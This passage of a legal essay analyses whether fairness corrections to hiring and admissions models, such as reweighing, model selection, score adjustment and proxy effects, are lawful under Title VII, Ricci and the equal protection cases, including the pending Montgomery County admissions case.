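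Reweighing also depends on sex, but the employer can find some support for it in *Ricci*. New Haven's consultants gave minority firefighters extra influence over the design of the exams, which is a kind of weighting, and Kennedy mentioned it as a sign of care. But the consultants did this to learn about the job from a wide range of people, whereas Kamiran and Calders choose their weights to equalise hiring rates. A rejected man could therefore argue that the company decided on the result first and then chose weights to produce it.

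Choosing among equally accurate models is the safest of the four. Of the two models with 84% accuracy described earlier, A selected 60 men and 36 women, and B selected 50 men and 46 women. Each applies one formula to everybody. A company that compares them on past applicants and picks B before the next round opens is designing a selection procedure, which *Ricci* permits. If the company scores this year's applicants with A, dislikes the gap and switches to B before making offers, that is much closer to what New Haven did.

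The statute also supports choosing B. At the third step of the disparate-impact test, a plaintiff who shows that B exists can win if the employer refuses to adopt it. It would be strange if an employer broke the same statute by adopting B before being sued. Scalia would answer that the statute requires something the Constitution forbids.

Raising individual applicants' scores is the clearest violation, at least for tests. Adding ten points to every woman's score alters the results on the basis of sex. The ban also covers separate cut-offs, such as accepting women at 60 and men at 70, which a developer might use to achieve equal opportunity. Adding points seems to be unlawful even when it corrects a known error. If graders had marked every woman ten points too low, adding ten points would make the scores right, but the employer would be safer having someone mark all the papers again without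 names.

### Whether designers may take race into account

Legal scholars disagree about how far the permission to design a fair test extends. Kroll, Huey, Barocas and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, read *Ricci* as a reason to deal with discrimination when designing a system, because changing it once the results are known may amount to disparate treatment. Barocas and Selbst had similarly written that after an employer starts using a model to make hiring decisions, it can correct the model only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact suit.

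Kim thinks they overstate the danger. In her view, New Haven's mistake was taking something away from identifiable people who had relied on an announced process. Applicants scored by a model usually don't know what it measures, so they can't have prepared for it, and nobody has a right to be judged by a particular model. *Ricci* stopped the city from discarding exam results, but it did not require the city to use the same exam next time. Kim points out that if knowing about a gap were enough to make a change unlawful, an employer could no longer change a practice once it learned that the practice was discriminatory.

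That argument is persuasive about dropping a bad model for future applicants, but less so about what the employer replaces it with. Title VII protects applicants who have no entitlement to a job. A woman whom a manager rejects because of her sex has a claim even if she never expected an interview. Similarly, a man who could show that the new model's designers marked him down because he is a man would not need to show that he had relied on the old model.

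In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, Bent (2020) goes further than Kim and argues that some race-aware corrections can survive both *Ricci* and the ban on adjusting scores. Defenders of this position can cite *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), in which the Supreme Court allowed some voluntary affirmative action plans under Title VII. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) defends a narrower use of race. A feature may predict success well for one group and badly for another, and a model that includes group membership can weigh the feature correctly for each. Hellman argues that the law does not always treat this as disparate treatment. Using race this way would help with the biased recommendation letters that Kleinberg and colleagues discuss, though two students with identical letters would get different predictions because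 of race.

The Office of Legal Counsel takes nearly the opposite position in its 2026 opinion. It regards even a neutral measure as intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance, and the victims are the members of whichever group is "balanced down". On this view, an employer that picked one of two equally accurate models because it selected more Black applicants would be discriminating against the white applicants the other model would have selected, even though neither model uses race. The Office also suggests that later decisions have fatally undercut *Weber* and *Johnson*.

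Little authority supports that proposition. The Office cites *Callais*, the case about electoral districts, and a dissent by Justice Alito from the Court's refusal to hear a case about school admissions. The proposition is also in tension with *Ricci*, since an employer can hardly design a test to be fair to every race without considering how each race is likely to do. One could reconcile the two by distinguishing between trying to make a test fair and trying to reach a particular racial balance. A developer could then safely remove a feature because it has nothing to do with the work, but not to bring a ratio up to 0.80. Since many developers have both reasons, a case could depend on their records of why they made each change.

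*Ricci* and the Office's argument are mainly about race, but employers can't assume that the law treats sex differently. Title VII prohibits discrimination based on either, and the Office notes that a federal appeals court applied *Ricci* to sex in 2011.

### Using the attribute in training but not in prediction

Many developers try to avoid the legal problem by using race or sex to train the model but not to score applicants. The model applies the same formula to every applicant, which looks like equal treatment. Kamiran and Calders preferred this approach, and many later methods use it.

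*Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2018) tested the compromise on artificial hiring data. Hiring depended on work experience, of which women had less on average. The data also included hair length, which was irrelevant to the job but differed between the sexes. An ordinary model used experience and hired more men. A model that was trained to equalise hiring rates, but was not given applicants' sex at the prediction stage, favoured applicants with long hair.

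Suppose the original model hires everyone with at least ten years' experience. The adjusted model gives one point for each year of experience and a tenth of a point for each centimetre of hair, and hires everyone who has at least 11 points.

| Applicant | Experience | Hair | Original model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with long hair | 9 years | 30 cm | Rejected | Hired (12) |
| Woman with short hair | 10 years | 5 cm | Hired | Rejected (10.5) |
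| Man with long hair | 9 years | 30 cm | Rejected | Hired (12) |
| Man with short hair | 10 years | 5 cm | Hired | Rejected (10.5) |

If most women have long hair and most men have short hair, a correction that favors long hair brings their hiring rates closer together. But a woman with short hair loses a job she would have had without the correction, and a man with long hair gains one. Lipton and colleagues found the same pattern in their data.

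They also used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers simulated prejudice by changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to "rejected". The correction then helped applicants who resembled women in features such as country and field of study, including some men, and hurt women who resembled men. Lipton and colleagues prove that for a given degree of parity, the most accurate approach is to use group membership openly and set a separate cut-off for each group. They argue that this would also be more honest, but Congress banned it for employment tests in 1991.

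Their objection is strongest when the groups really differ in the qualification, as in the hair example. But if prejudiced managers had rejected women, the uncorrected model might already take points off for long hair. A correction that brought the weight on hair back to zero would then remove an irrelevant penalty instead of adding an irrelevant bonus. Some of the men who gained in the admissions experiment may have been regaining points they had lost because of the altered labels. A developer could check the corrected weights for irrelevant bonuses in a small model, but not easily in one with thousands of features.

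Withholding sex from the final model helps an employer comply with the ban on adjusting scores, because the employer never alters anyone's result. It gives less protection against a claim of disparate treatment. An employer that told its recruiters to favour long hair to hire more women would have trouble calling the rule neutral, and having a computer find the rule does not obviously change that.

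### Admissions after *Students for Fair Admissions*

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina acted unlawfully by considering applicants' race in admissions. It found that the universities' goals were too vague for a court to measure, that a preference for some applicants necessarily counts against others when places are limited, and that the programmes had no clear end point. Applicants may still write about how race has affected their lives, as long as the college judges them as individuals.

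A college's model therefore can't add points for race. The decision also creates a problem with old records that favoured minority applicants. The university that Lee and colleagues studied had favoured under-represented minorities, and a model trained on its decisions learned to do so too. If a college trains a model on admissions decisions from before 2023, the labels may reflect a preference the Court has since declared unlawful, and some of that preference could survive in proxies after the college deletes race. The college would then face pressure to remove a preference for minority applicants rather than a bias against them, and it would be just as hard to tell which applicants it would otherwise have admitted.

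The Court also warned that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". Several public school systems have since had to defend admissions rules that don't mention race. Fairfax County, Virginia, dropped the entrance exam for Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology in 2020 and reserved places for strong students at every middle school. Asian American students' share of offers fell from over 70% to about 54%. A parents' group, Coalition for TJ, sued and won in the trial court. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed in 2023 because Asian American students submitted about 49% of the applications and still received a larger share of offers. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, over the dissent of Justices Alito and Thomas.

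Other appeals courts have split on whether this comparison should decide a case, according to *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Roper, Kieser and colleagues, 2026), written for parents challenging a similar policy. In Boston, a judge found that three of the seven school committee members had some racial animus, but the challengers lost because they could not show the required overall effect. In New York, the Second Circuit let a case continue even though a new plan admitted more Asian American students in some years. It reasoned that a policy with a racial motive is not lawful merely because it "underperforms". The Third Circuit sided with the Second Circuit in a 2026 case from Philadelphia.

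### The Montgomery County case

Roper and colleagues represent parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, which has four selective middle school programmes. In 2016 a consultant's report found large racial disparities in admissions. The district then began comparing applicants with others at schools of similar poverty levels and made entry harder for students who had many academic peers at their own school. At the science programme in Takoma Park, Asian American students' share of invitations fell from 45.6% to 31.5%.

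The parents sued in 2020, and the district soon replaced these rules with a lottery for students who score at the 85th percentile or above. Because the district still compares students only with those at schools of similar poverty, the score a student needs differs from school to school. The parents say that for the science programmes, a student at one of the richest schools needs a score at the 93rd percentile of the whole district, while a student at one of the poorest needs only the 60th. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) quotes the district's reply that the plan is "a colorblind lottery".

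The trial judge dismissed the challenge to the lottery because, K-12 Dive reports, the parents could not show that Asian American students made up a smaller share of admissions than of applicants. The Fourth Circuit affirmed in February 2026, relying on *Coalition for TJ*. On 19 October the justices agreed to hear the parents' appeal, but they replaced the parents' question with their own. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), the question is whether someone challenging "a facially neutral admissions policy as racially discriminatory" has to prove that the targeted group "suffered an aggregate disparate impact relative to its share of the applicant pool". The parents' opening brief is due on 10 December and the district's on 19 January 2027.

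Suppose a public college has 200 places and receives 1,000 applications, 400 of them from Asian American students. Its old process admitted 120 Asian American applicants. The college now trains a model to narrow racial gaps without using race as an input, and the model admits 90 Asian American applicants. Their share of the class has dropped from 60% to 45%, which is still above their 40% share of the applications.

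If the Supreme Court agrees with the Fourth Circuit, a challenge to this model would fail before a court considered why the college built it. A challenger could proceed only if the number of Asian American students fell below 80, or 40%. Alito objected in *Coalition for TJ* that such a rule lets officials discriminate against any group that continues to outperform the others.

If the Court rejects the requirement, challengers could move directly to proving the college's purpose. If the college used a model, evidence of that purpose might be easy to find, because a developer who searched for the version with the smallest racial gap has probably kept the instructions and the results of each attempt. The college would not automatically lose, because the question before the justices concerns only the effect a challenger must prove. They could leave undecided whether wanting a smaller gap is a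 discriminatory purpose. They could also reject the applicant pool as the benchmark and still require some other proof of harm.

Any benchmark for harm requires an assumption about what a fair process would have done. The parents compare the new results with the old ones, which makes sense only if the old criteria were fair. The Fourth Circuit's comparison of admissions with applications assumes that applicants from every group are about equally qualified, which is close to the "we're all equal" assumption behind feature repair.

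The ruling will interpret the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, which binds public schools and public employers but not private companies. But Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the ruling could affect disparate-impact law in employment, and *Ricci* is a precedent for borrowing constitutional standards. A private employer would gain little from a ruling in the district's favour, because Title VII protects "any individual", so a rejected white applicant can sue for disparate treatment even if white applicants did well overall.

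### Proof of specific past discrimination

Even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts that decision makers may sometimes use race to remedy "specific instances of past discrimination". An employer with good evidence that its own managers discriminated might try to justify correcting its training data on that ground. How much evidence it needs depends on which rule it is trying to satisfy.

Under *Ricci*, the employer has to show that it would probably lose a disparate-impact case over its model, which it can do without identifying any victim. The tainted model's ratio of 0.50 would not be enough by itself, since New Haven's ratios were about as low. But consultants had built New Haven's exams from a study of the job, and a model that only imitates old hiring decisions has no comparable basis. If 38 of 40 randomly chosen women with good résumés passed a blind-graded work sample, and the model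 ranked such women below men who did no better on it, the employer would have strong evidence that the model's scores were not job related.

To defend the correction against claims by men who lose by it, the company must prove that its old model was probably unlawful, and women whom that model rejected could use the same proof to sue. The Office's lenient reading of business necessity would also make the correction harder to defend. If almost any rational purpose justified a model, few employers could show a strong basis for expecting to lose a disparate impact suit, which they would need to justify a correction that uses race or sex.

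The constitutional cases require something more specific. The Office quotes the Supreme Court as requiring "specific, identified instances" of discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute. A developer can rarely identify such instances from a hiring file. In the version of the managers example where only 300 of the 400 women with good résumés were qualified, the managers hired 200 of those 300. A résumé audit could show that they had turned away a third of the qualified women, and so that 100 of the 200 rejections were wrong, but not which ones. A court might accept that as specific enough, because it identifies the employer, the job and the period. Or it might require the victims to be identified, which the audit could not do.

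The size of the correction matters too. On those figures, the proved discrimination would justify changing the equivalent of 100 women's labels, perhaps by recording each of the 200 rejected women as half hired. The model would then score women with good résumés at 0.75 and men with equally good résumés at 1. Kamiran and Calders's formula would also change 100 women's labels, but it would demote 100 men as well, and the audit provides no evidence against those men. The company therefore can't close the whole gap without correcting for more discrimination than it can prove.

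Correcting training labels is easier to defend as a way to stop repeating an error than as compensation for it. A corrected model does nothing for the women whom the managers rejected years ago, and the women it helps next year may never have suffered discrimination by the company. St George's, by contrast, provided a remedy in the ordinary sense when it offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

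An employer that can afford new assessments may not need to use applicants' sex. It could give the same work sample to a random selection of applicants, have graders mark the results without seeing names, and train a new model on those marks. Every label would come from a person's own performance under one standard, so the company would not have to adjust anyone's score or give one sex's records more weight. A rejected man could still allege that the company chose the task for its effect on the balance between men and women, and the company would have to explain how the task related to the job.
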